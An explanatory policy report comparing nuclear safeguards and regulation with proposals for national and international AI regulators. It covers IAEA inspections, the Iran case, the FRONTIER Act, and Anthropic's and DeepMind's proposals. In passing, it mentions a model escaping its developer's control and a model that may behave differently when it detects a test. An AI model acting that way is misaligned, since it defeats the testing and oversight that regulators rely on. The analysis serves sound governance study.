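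The agency carries out a modest number of checks. In 2025 it conducted nearly 3,000 field verifications in 191 states, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). It also collected nearly 1,000 samples and acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images. The IAEA counted over 3,000 inspections at more than 1,300 facilities in 2024. That averages a little over two per facility, but inspectors visit the most sensitive plants much more often and many others less.

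Some states receive hardly any checks, because countries with very little nuclear material can sign a "small quantities protocol" that suspends most of the usual procedures. The IAEA drew conclusions for 175 of the 190 states where it applied safeguards in 2024. The other 15 had an old version of the protocol that, in the agency's view, leaves it too little access to reach a credible conclusion.

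The IAEA's work is inexpensive by the standards of nuclear regulation. Its regular budget has recently been a little over €400 million a year, of which roughly €150 million goes to safeguards. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees one country, spends more than $900 million a year.

### What the arithmetic can miss

For each area of a plant, inspectors check a simple balance:

**Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock**

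If a plant starts the year with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 1,000 kg, ships 950 kg and ends with 248 kg, 2 kg is unaccounted for. The unaccounted amount should be zero but almost never is, because material sticks to pipes or goes out with the waste, and every measurement has some error. Inspectors have to decide whether the 2 kg comes from these normal causes or from theft.

The IAEA measures missing nuclear material in "significant quantities". One significant quantity is roughly the amount from which somebody might be able to make a bomb, allowing for losses during manufacture. It is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20% uranium-235. In July 2025 the IAEA reminded Iran that it aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month.

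At a large plant, measurement error can exceed the amount of material needed for a bomb. Japan designed its Rokkasho reprocessing plant to handle about 8,000 kg of plutonium a year. At that volume, a 1% measurement error would mean an uncertainty of 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

The smallest loss that inspectors could reliably detect is even larger. Suppose the 80 kg is one standard deviation, and inspectors want a 95% chance of detecting a loss and no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm. The loss must then be about 3.3 standard deviations, or around 260 kg, which is enough for more than 30 bombs.

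Inspectors can detect smaller losses by closing the balance more often. In one month the plant handles about 667 kg, and a 1% error is less than 7 kg. The smallest loss they could reliably detect falls to about 22 kg, though this ignores errors in measuring the stock. A thief could still take less than that each month, and a badly calibrated instrument gives the same error every time. At large plants the agency therefore also relies on cameras, continuous measurements and inspectors on site while the plant runs.

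In 2003 Japanese officials acknowledged that the Tokai reprocessing plant had recovered 206 kg less plutonium than expected since 1977. They later attributed most of the gap to waste, radioactive decay and poor initial estimates, but could not account for 59 kg. Nobody produced evidence of theft. The missing material had probably never existed or had gone into the waste, but accounting alone could not prove this.

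Ordinary power reactors are much easier because their fuel comes in solid assemblies that inspectors can count. (Accounting for AI chips would be closer to this than to weighing plutonium.)

### Iraq and the limits of declarations

Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement in the 1980s. Inspectors visited its main nuclear centre at Tuwaitha about twice a year and found the declared material in place. In other buildings at the same centre, Iraqi scientists were secretly working on ways to enrich uranium for a bomb, and Iraq was building a large enrichment plant elsewhere.

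The IAEA learned the extent of Iraq's secret nuclear programme only after the Gulf War of 1991, when the Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in the country. That June, Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots as inspectors photographed trucks carrying enrichment equipment. The inspectors also learned that in 1990 Iraq had begun a crash programme to make a bomb from the highly enriched fuel they had been checking, and had planned to do so in the months between two inspections.

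The declared accounts had balanced, but they left out a whole weapons programme. The agency responded by asking states to report a new plant as soon as they decided to build it, rather than about six months before nuclear material arrived. In 1997 the Board approved the Additional Protocol, under which a state must also declare its uranium mines, nuclear research and manufacture of equipment such as centrifuges. It also lets inspectors visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces for traces of nuclear material.

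States can refuse the Additional Protocol. If a state has both the protocol and a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force, the agency can eventually reach the "broader conclusion" that all of the state's nuclear material is in peaceful use, including any it might have hidden. The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, noted that the agency had reached this conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating another 63.

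Undeclared nuclear material can stay hidden for years. Israel bombed a building at Deir el-Zour in Syria in 2007, and the IAEA concluded four years later that it was very likely an undeclared reactor. In September 2026 the agency reported 73 tonnes of undeclared natural uranium metal at a newly declared site there, according to the Associated Press' *IAEA reports 73 tonnes of undeclared Syrian uranium at Deir el-Zour* (2026). The agency attributed the uranium to the government of Bashar al-Assad, which fell in 2024.

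### North Korea's withdrawal

The agency's inspectors detected a false declaration by North Korea. When its safeguards agreement took effect in 1992, the country declared that it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium, all in 1990. Laboratory analysis of the inspectors' samples showed that it had separated plutonium on several occasions. The agency asked to see two sites where it suspected North Korea was keeping waste from the undeclared separation, and North Korea refused.

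North Korea announced in March 1993 that it would leave the NPT, but suspended its withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect. Under a 1994 deal with the United States, it froze its plutonium production while inspectors watched, in exchange for fuel oil and two new reactors. The deal collapsed in 2002 after American officials accused it of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December and announced its withdrawal again in January 2003. It tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006.

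Better measurements would have made little difference in North Korea's case. Governments had known for more than ten years that its declaration was false, but they disagreed about what to do, and none wanted a war. The Security Council imposed sanctions only after North Korea tested a nuclear weapon. An AI treaty with an exit clause like the Non-Proliferation Treaty's would leave a country free to use what it had built as a member, unless the treaty required it to give up the relevant chips or models when it left.

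### Iran and the state of inspections

An exiled opposition group revealed Iran's secret nuclear sites in 2002. The exposure came from outside the accounting system, as it had in Iraq and later would in Syria. Inspectors then confirmed the violations, and the IAEA reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006.

Under a 2015 deal with six world powers, Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, keep only a small stock and accept unusually extensive inspections. In return, the other governments lifted sanctions. Wasil and colleagues note that the United States left the deal in 2018 while the IAEA was still verifying Iran's compliance. Iran then gradually stopped complying as American sanctions tightened. By June 2025 it had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). At 60%, that stock contains about 265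 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Enriching it further to the 90% typical of weapons would take relatively little work.

On 12 June 2025 the Board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined the attacks on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

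Some inspections resumed that autumn. In November 2025 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, reported that inspectors had visited many of the undamaged facilities. On 20 November the Board passed a resolution demanding information about Iran's uranium, and Iran ended the agreement that allowed these visits the same day. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and all inspections stopped.

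Since then, inspectors have reportedly returned only to the Bushehr nuclear power plant, in June and September 2026. Murphy (2026) reported on 19 November, in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, that Iran had still not let inspectors into the bombed sites or explained what happened to its highly enriched uranium. The agency cannot say where the uranium is or how much remains.

Iran has also declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan that inspectors have never seen. They were due to visit on the day the first attacks began, and the agency still does not know the plant's exact location, according to the Associated Press report *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Satellite images have shown vehicles near the entrance to a tunnel complex where Iran stored some of its enriched uranium, but they cannot show what is inside.

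Iran says it cannot discuss inspections while the United States threatens further attacks. It has also raised concerns about confidentiality, because the American government offered up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear programme. The IAEA replies that the safeguards agreement remains binding and that Iran cannot suspend it. The agency is right about the legal obligation, but Iran's concern is understandable, because detailed knowledge of a nuclear site would help anyone who wants to bomb it. Governments may have similar worries about AI inspectors who know where the largest data centres are and how their owners protect them.

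### The Security Council and the veto

Once the Board has reported a violation, the Security Council can impose sanctions or authorise force. The Council's five permanent members are also the five nuclear-weapon states under the NPT, and any of them can veto either measure.

When the Board reported Iran to the UN Security Council in 2006, the permanent members agreed enough to act. The Council ordered Iran to stop certain nuclear activities and imposed several rounds of sanctions when it refused, as the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) recounts. The pressure helped bring about the 2015 nuclear deal, but Iran was building centrifuges throughout those years.

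The Board made the second referral on 9 September 2026 by 23 votes to 3, with Russia, China and Niger against and eight countries abstaining, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). The four Western governments behind the move had held it back since the 2025 finding to give Iran time to change course, as they explained in the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). The referral therefore came 15 months after the formal finding, which itself followed years of deliberation, while AI developers replace their models much faster than that.

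On 17 September Russia and China vetoed an American resolution in the UN Security Council to keep a panel of experts that monitored sanctions on Iran. Eleven of the Council's 15 members voted for it. Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026) describes a more basic disagreement. France said the old UN sanctions had legally returned in September 2025, while Russia said the Council had finished with the Iranian nuclear issue when the resolution on the 2015 deal expired a month later.

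The General Assembly debated the veto on 1 October but had no power to override it. Vetoes have also blocked attempts to end the war that began with the American and Israeli strikes in February, according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026). Grossi again asked Iran for access at a Council meeting on 27 October. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reported that observers saw the referral as largely symbolic.

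### The weapon states' exemption

Each of the five nuclear-weapon states has a voluntary safeguards agreement rather than a comprehensive one. The state lists civilian facilities that the IAEA may inspect, and the agency chooses a few of them. The state can later take a facility off the list or move material out of safeguards. Its weapons and military plants are outside the system.

The United States and the United Kingdom first made these offers in 1967 for commercial reasons. Companies in countries such as West Germany and Japan feared that inspections would cost them money and expose trade secrets, while their American competitors would avoid both. The offers made the treaty look fairer, but inspections could not show that either country had no weapons programme, since both legally had nuclear arsenals.

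The IAEA's full inspections apply to countries that have promised to do without nuclear weapons. The leading AI companies are American and Chinese, and neither government has offered to do without frontier models. Both governments can also veto Security Council action. The biggest problem with copying the IAEA for AI may be that the new agency would inspect the countries that matter least and would need the United States and China to allow enforcement against themselves.

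Arms control between the United States and Russia is probably a better precedent for inspections between rivals. Under the START treaties, each side counted the other's missiles and warheads on site. These inspections also depended on political relations. According to Wasil and colleagues, Russia halted inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in New START, the last of these treaties, six months later.

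### Did safeguards slow the spread of nuclear weapons?

In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s; today nine do. As far as anyone knows, no state has built a bomb from declared material while under comprehensive safeguards. Countries that wanted weapons built secret plants, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty or never joined it, all of which are slower or more conspicuous than taking material from a civilian plant.

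Safeguards deserve some of the credit for the limited spread of nuclear weapons, but it is hard to say how much. American military protection gave allies such as West Germany and Japan less reason to build their own weapons, and controls on nuclear exports made weapons harder to build. Wasil and colleagues compare nuclear safeguards with the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. The Soviet Union violated the convention by running a large secret weapons programme until defectors exposed it. But biological weapons are easier to hide than enrichment plants, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of inspection.

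Inspectors are also useful when a government wants to prove that it has nothing to hide. South Africa joined the NPT in 1991 and revealed two years later that it had built and dismantled six bombs. IAEA inspectors examined the records and material and found no sign that the country had kept anything back. In March 2003, the agency reported finding no evidence that Iraq had resumed its nuclear weapons programme. It was right, but the United States and its allies invaded anyway.

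### Nuclear safety and the operators' own association

The Convention on Nuclear Safety is much weaker than the safeguards system. It covers only civilian nuclear power plants on land and has no inspectors or penalties. After the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, Switzerland proposed an amendment that would have pushed members to improve older plants towards modern standards. The United States and several other countries opposed it, and in 2015 the members instead adopted a declaration of principles that was not legally binding.

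Governments can invite the IAEA to send a review team of foreign experts. Some teams spend about three weeks at a power plant, and others examine the national regulator. Each team makes recommendations and usually returns later to see what has changed.

IAEA reviews of national regulators can be mild in their criticism. In 2007 an IAEA team examined Japan's regulator, which belonged to the same ministry that promoted nuclear power. The team judged the regulator effectively independent but recommended making its role clearer in law. After the Fukushima accident, a commission of Japan's parliament blamed the accident on collusion between the government, the regulator and the plant's owner, and Japan created a new regulator. The IAEA's head at the time, Yukiya Amano, suggested that the agency review a randomly chosen tenth of the world's reactors over three years, but governments kept the reviews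 voluntary.

Operators went further among themselves, founding the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), the international counterpart of INPO, in Moscow in 1989. An accident at the Leningrad plant in 1975 had revealed some weaknesses in Chernobyl's reactor design, but Soviet officials did not pass the lessons on to Chernobyl's operators. WANO gave companies on both sides of the Cold War a way to exchange such warnings directly. Every company that runs a commercial nuclear power plant now belongs to WANO, which reviews plants confidentially, as INPO does.

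The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) cannot close a plant, and before Fukushima it paid little attention to what operators should do during an accident. It later widened its reviews and made them more frequent. Its founding is encouraging for AI because American and Soviet operators agreed to share lessons about accidents while their governments still had thousands of nuclear weapons aimed at each other. Unlike frontier AI developers, though, those operators were not commercial rivals.

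## Proposals for a national AI regulator

An international agency like the IAEA works through governments, so it can do little about AI companies that their own governments do not control. National regulators would therefore need most of the power in the three-level proposal. During 2026, several prominent Americans described what a US regulator might look like, and members of Congress drafted bills. Because none of these agencies has operated yet, studying the designs can reveal gaps and contradictions but not whether an agency would prevent accidents.

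### From a nuclear-style commission to self-regulation

Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, called in June 2026 for an AI agency like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). A company needs the NRC's permission before it builds a reactor, so an exact copy of that system would require a developer to get permission before it trained a model. The more detailed proposals from that summer mostly leave out this requirement.

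The law professor Cass Sunstein (2026), in *The AI Regulatory Commission*, also took the NRC as a starting point. Sunstein wants five commissioners, because a group deliberates more than a single head. They could investigate companies, demand regular reports, write rules, impose fines and issue emergency orders. Sunstein leaves open whether the commission should license companies and whether the industry should fund it. The licensing question matters most, because licensing would make companies wait for approval instead of letting them go ahead until the commission stops them.

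Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, prefers the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as a template. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei proposes compulsory outside testing for every AI model above a compute threshold. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. If the risks were unacceptable, the government could block the release or reverse it. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects.

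Amodei thinks nuclear-style regulation may become necessary, perhaps soon, but worries that detailed rules written too early will miss the real dangers. Based on Anthropic's experience with its own safety policies, he thinks requirements of little value can easily take up 95% of the compliance effort. This worry is reasonable, but he also complains in the same essay that Congress can take years to act, and he gives no test for when nuclear-style regulation would become necessary.

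Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, would start with less government involvement. His *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026) proposes a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that polices US brokerages under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Industry would provide most of the funding. At first, developers would voluntarily submit their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States.

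The body would also decide which models count as frontier models, using benchmark scores that it updates regularly. This would catch a dangerous model that needed little computation to train, which a compute threshold would miss. But a developer might find ways to score just below the cutoff.

Hassabis told Axios that independent members should hold a majority on the proposed body's board and that the body should ideally start work before the end of 2026 (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*). *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) lists Microsoft's chief executive and Elon Musk among those who praised the idea, and cites a Bloomberg report that the White House was considering a similar body under the SEC.

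The comparison with FINRA is weakest in the voluntary phase. Federal law requires nearly every brokerage that deals with the public to join FINRA, which can fine or expel its members. Hassabis's body would have no such power over a developer that declined to take part. Kahn reports a similar criticism from Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, who accepted the practical case for starting with volunteers but wanted a precise plan for making the system mandatory.

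### The bills in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. It was a 269-page draft for public comment, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026), and they had not yet introduced it in Congress. The draft proposed auditing the largest developers twice a year and freezing state laws about AI development for three years. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported opposition from labour unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats.

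On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced one part of the draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). The House sent it to two committees the same day, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no further action by early September. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none of the 11 AI bills committees approved over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September.

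The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides companies by size:

| Company | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model; report serious safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; pay for a yearly outside audit; report to the Commerce Department on the risks of internal use, normally every three months |
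| Very large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years | Hire a licensed verifier to judge whether its precautions are adequate |

The yearly auditor checks whether a company follows its own safety framework. The verifier would have the harder job of deciding whether the framework is good enough. It would report to the company and the Commerce Department at the same time, at least every six months, and it would cover internal deployment as well as public release.

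Under the FRONTIER Act, if the verifier finds a weakness, the company has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do about it. The verifier then gives an opinion on whether that is enough. The bill itself does not oblige the company to make the recommended changes, but the Commerce Department might be able to require them by regulation. Unlike the NRC, which responds to a declining plant in steps, the bill provides few measures between a critical report and an emergency.

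In an emergency, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A temporary order would last up to 45 days, and the company could ask for a hearing within the first ten. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it. Before a final order, courts could hear only constitutional objections. Companies that disobeyed would face fines of up to $10 million a day, and individuals up to ten years in prison.

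An emergency order requires an "imminent catastrophic risk". A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property, for example because a model helps with a weapon or escapes its developer's control. The bill defines "imminent" as "present or impending". Because the word describes the risk, a literal reading requires that the danger already exist or be about to arise, even if the disaster itself is not close. A court might read it more narrowly.

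Anthropic has supported a different bill. The company had been showing members of Congress a confidential draft, which Politico published on 16 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft has nearly the same thresholds for death and damage as the FRONTIER Act. Outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and could take payment from the developers they examined. However, they would not need a licence, and the government would have to persuade a court before it could block a model (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

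Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that Anthropic's draft bill could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the bill translated the company's published ideas and did not include everything the company wanted to become law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes this reply and rejects it, arguing that a company that circulates a bill is telling Congress what it would accept. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the section that overrides state laws.

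The draft is narrower than Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published four months earlier, which listed going to court as one of several options. Another option was to let an agency ban a developer's further releases until the developer corrected a violation, such as a missing or inadequate evaluation. The agency would not need to prove that disaster was imminent.

| Proposal | Who checks | Who can block a model | When | Who pays for the checks |
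|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunstein's commission | The commission, through investigations and company reports | The commission, by emergency order | Undecided | Possibly AI companies |
| Amodei's agency | The government or private testers that it authorises | The government | Before or after release | Undecided |
| Hassabis's standards body | The body, with federal agencies and laboratories | Nobody at first; later, models would have to pass its tests | Up to 30 days before release | Mostly the industry |
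| FRONTIER Act | Auditors and licensed verifiers | The Secretary of Commerce | At any stage, but only in an emergency | The developer |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Registered evaluators | A court, at the government's request | Before or after release, if the risk is imminent | Possibly the developer |

### Before training, internal use or release

None of the proposals in the table clearly requires a regulator's approval before training. The FRONTIER Act would bar a large developer from developing or operating a frontier model without a current registration, but to register, a company would only have to identify itself, its main owners and a contact person, and pay a fee. The bill gives the Commerce Department no grounds for refusing a company that does this.

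A regulator has good reason to wait until a model is trained before reviewing it, because nobody knows exactly what the model will be able to do before then. An earlier review could assess only the company's plans and security. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had a similar problem with its old construction permits, which it granted before reactor designs were finished.

If a regulator waits until release to check a model, the company may already have used it internally for months, and someone may have stolen it. If the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can keep a copy and the regulator cannot later recall it. A check before wide internal use would catch more of these dangers than one before release, and the regulator would still have a finished model to test.

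### Making the developer prove safety

In 1937 an American company sold a medicine dissolved in a poisonous liquid, and more than 100 people died. The company had not tested the mixture for toxicity, and no law required it to. Congress then made companies submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. At first, companies could sell the drug if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not object in time. Since 1962, they have had to wait for the FDA's approval.

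The argument for treating AI developers this way is that they should bear the consequences when too little is known about a model's risks. A developer knows more about its model than anyone else and has the money to study it. If the government must prove that a model is dangerous, a company that runs fewer tests produces less evidence that could be used against it. Requiring the company to prove that the model is safe gives it a reason to test, because missing evidence delays its own release.

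The FRONTIER Act splits the burden of proof between developers and the government. A very large developer must satisfy a verifier that its precautions are adequate, but failing to do so would not by itself stop a release. In a hearing on an emergency order, the Secretary must show that there is enough evidence to support the order.

The main objection is that nobody knows how to supply the proof, because AI has no equivalent of the nuclear industry's long record of pump and valve failures. Amodei's choice of aviation has the same problem, because the FAA expects a failure that could destroy an airliner to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours.

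Testing alone cannot easily fill the gap. If a failure has probability *p* each time someone uses a model, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million, a tester needs about three million trials without a failure. A model that answers a billion requests a day could still fail up to 1,000 times a day at that rate. The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use, but a person trying to build a weapon will search for a request that works, and a model may behave differently if it detects a test.

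The FRONTIER Act calls precautions acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test is hard to apply because two competent verifiers could easily differ tenfold in their estimates of the risk, and neither could prove the other wrong. Suppose a model brings $50 billion in benefits and could cause a disaster costing $1 trillion. If one verifier puts the chance of disaster at 1%, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model passes. If the other puts it at 10%, the expected loss is $100 billion and the model fails.

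The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) made a related criticism of the federal plan that OpenAI published in June. It argued that the plan's most important requirements, including evaluations of severe risks and outside audits, depend on methods that "do not yet exist".

Aviation offers a partial answer. Engineers cannot calculate a meaningful failure rate for an aircraft's software either, so regulators instead require stricter development and testing for software whose failure would do more harm. But these methods depend on tracing each piece of code to a written requirement, and nobody can do this for the billions of numbers inside an AI model.

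A developer can also try to show that its model is incapable of the harm in question. If experts with full access to the model cannot get useful help with a biological weapon, the developer's argument does not depend on how often the model's safeguards fail. Once a model is capable enough to help, the developer has to rely on the safeguards.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a paper from November 2026, borrows two other ideas from nuclear regulation by proposing hazard levels for AI and examiners inside companies. A regulator can rank hazards by how bad the harm could be without first calculating how likely it is. Examiners on site would see failed tests and staff objections that a company might leave out of a report, although they could still miss problems, as the NRC's resident inspectors did at Davis-Besse.

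The objection is therefore a good reason to reject a rule that demands a precise failure rate, which would either stop every frontier release or lead companies to produce numbers that nobody believes. A regulator could still require specific tests, full access for outsiders and a written argument that experts can challenge. But if it approves a model on this basis, it should not claim the kind of confidence that the NRC has in a pump.

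### Capture by large companies

Regulatory capture, which rarely requires bribery, happens when an agency comes to serve the companies it oversees. The agency may rely on the industry for money, information and its staff's future jobs, or large companies may help write rules that their smaller competitors cannot afford to follow.

Heads of the leading AI companies have written several of the most detailed proposals, which is a reason for suspicion. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security staff for a complicated approval process. The executives may also be sincere, and they know the technology better than most legislators. Judging the rules they favour makes more sense than judging their motives.

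FINRA's critics offer some evidence against Hassabis's model. Kahn cites a former head of enforcement who said that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted", but did not use it in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises law firms in securities disputes, counted at least 13 brokerages that seemed to qualify. SLCG's count is not neutral, because its clients include people who sue brokerages, but it is still surprising that FINRA restricted none.

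Government agencies have the same difficulty. The FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, partly because they had the expertise. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after a flight-control system pushed their noses down. The FAA had not fully understood that system. An AI agency with too few specialists would probably come to depend on developers similarly.

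Private verifiers also create a danger that Anthropic's framework calls "evaluator shopping". A developer that chooses and pays its own evaluator can look for a lenient one, and an evaluator that wants more work has a reason to be lenient. Anthropic suggests that the government rate the evaluators and assign good ones to developers at random. The government or a common industry fund could pay the evaluators.

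A 2013 study in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* provides experimental evidence for this suggestion. Duflo and colleagues worked with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had been hiring their own pollution auditors. For a random half of nearly 500 factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories polluted less. AI auditors hired by the companies they audit would have the same incentive to please their clients, though rechecking might work less well for AI because judging a model is much harder than measuring smoke.

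The FRONTIER Act lets developers choose their verifier, but it requires verifiers to prove their independence from the AI industry. A verifier can lose its licence if the models it approved lack adequate protection, and the Commerce Department can order an extra assessment at any time. However, the bill protects licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over catastrophic harm. This would probably persuade more organisations to apply for licences, but it would also remove one reason for verifiers to be careful.

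There may also be too few verifiers at first. The duty to hire one begins a year after the Commerce Department licenses the first organisation with room for a client. The bill sets no deadline for issuing that licence, and the strictest checks will never start if no organisation qualifies.

### The burden on small companies

Compliance costs usually weigh most on small companies, because a safety report costs about the same to write whether a company has a thousand customers or a hundred million. Critics of the NRC say small reactor designers face a similar burden. The usual response is to exempt most companies. Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said it covered only "the handful of companies" with the most powerful models (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).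 Hassabis would also exempt start-ups and universities whose models are behind the frontier.

This mostly answers the worry about cost, but a company's size is a poor guide to the danger of its models. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer counts as large only if it meets both the revenue test and the spending test. A laboratory could therefore spend $5 billion on a frontier model, sell nothing, and have no duty to publish a safety framework or pay for an audit. Anthropic's framework avoids this by covering developers that meet either test, though with different thresholds.

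The compute threshold has a similar gap. Anthropic proposes starting at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's figure, and expects dangerous models to need less computation over time. The bill lets the Commerce Department raise its threshold by regulation but not lower it. If training becomes more efficient, the department would need a new law from Congress to cover models that fall below the threshold.

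Emergency orders can apply to any frontier developer, whatever its revenue. But the government would know less about smaller developers, since they would have no auditor or verifier to warn it.

### The Supreme Court and independent agencies

For most of its history the NRC has been an independent agency, so a president could not dismiss a commissioner over policy. The Supreme Court accepted this kind of protection in 1935 but largely abandoned it in 2026 in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about Trump's firing of a Federal Trade Commission member. Sunstein writes that the Federal Reserve Board is an exception, possibly with a few others, and thinks Congress probably could not now make an AI commission independent.

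An official who can stop a product worth billions of dollars will come under pressure to spare the president's friends or punish critics. The government's existing AI testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has already had trouble keeping a director. Kahn reports that the Trump administration replaced its first choice because he had once worked for Anthropic, and that the next director resigned after about three months.

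Sunstein suggests that a president could publicly promise not to fire commissioners without good cause. No court would enforce the promise, but breaking it might embarrass the president. A five-member commission would still have some value, because its members would have to argue with each other and could publish their disagreements.

A private body like Hassabis's would still face part of the problem. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage before the SEC could review the decision. If courts applied the same reasoning to AI, a private body could run the tests, but a government official would have to make the final decision on banning a model.

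Congress can also limit officials' powers rather than protect their jobs. Anthropic's framework suggests that an agency act only on listed violations and never on its own assessment of risk. This would make favouritism harder, but it would leave the agency unable to act on a risk that outside evaluators missed. The FRONTIER Act would give the Secretary of Commerce more discretion, checked by written reasons, hearings, court review and notice to Congress within three days. It would also stop the president from using other laws to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

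These safeguards restrain a Secretary who acts too readily but do much less about one who refuses to act. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary within 72 hours, but the Secretary may then do nothing without explaining why. Congress could partly fix this by requiring the Secretary to issue a written decision on every such warning within a few days.

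## Proposals for an international agency and its share of the work

An international AI body could inspect AI companies itself or check that each country's regulator does. This choice determines who sees a developer's secrets and how quickly anyone outside the country would notice a violation. Nuclear regulation offers precedent for both approaches, because the IAEA verifies nuclear material inside plants but leaves accident prevention to national regulators.

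Two detailed plans differ on what an international agency should oversee. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, wants an agency that monitors individual AI projects, while Robert Trager and eleven co-authors want an organisation that certifies countries.

### An agency that monitors projects

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, bases the whole plan on control of chips. Training a frontier model takes a huge number of advanced chips, which very few companies can make. Belfield counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each item on the nuclear exporters' control list, but only one to three companies for many of the steps in making AI chips. Governments that control the chips can therefore decide who trains frontier models, as long as better models keep needing more computation. Belfield accepts that the plan would be much less useful otherwise.

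The plan starts with national rules for training runs above a compute threshold of about 10²⁶ operations. These rules would tighten in four phases:

1. A company tells its government about a planned run. Later it must also submit a "safety case", a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, and eventually it might need the regulator's approval before it starts.
2. The company protects its models from theft, to a standard that rises as they become more capable.
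3. Data centres report how they use their chips, and auditors check the reports.
4. The regulator decides whether the company may release the finished model.

A company that refused to take part would lose the right to assemble a large number of advanced chips. Requiring approval before training is stricter than anything in the main American proposals of 2026.

The International AI Agency would come from cooperation between national AI security institutes, in five phases of its own:

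1. The institutes test a new generation of frontier models, which Belfield expected them to do in 2025.
2. They share data, staff and methods, and agree on the best way to run each kind of test.
3. Governments turn these methods into common standards at international AI summits.
4. The agency begins monitoring. It first compares companies' promises with their publications and with independent findings, then tries remote cryptographic checks on whether chips are in use.
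5. Inspectors visit the largest data centres, perhaps only to examine randomly chosen chips for tampering.

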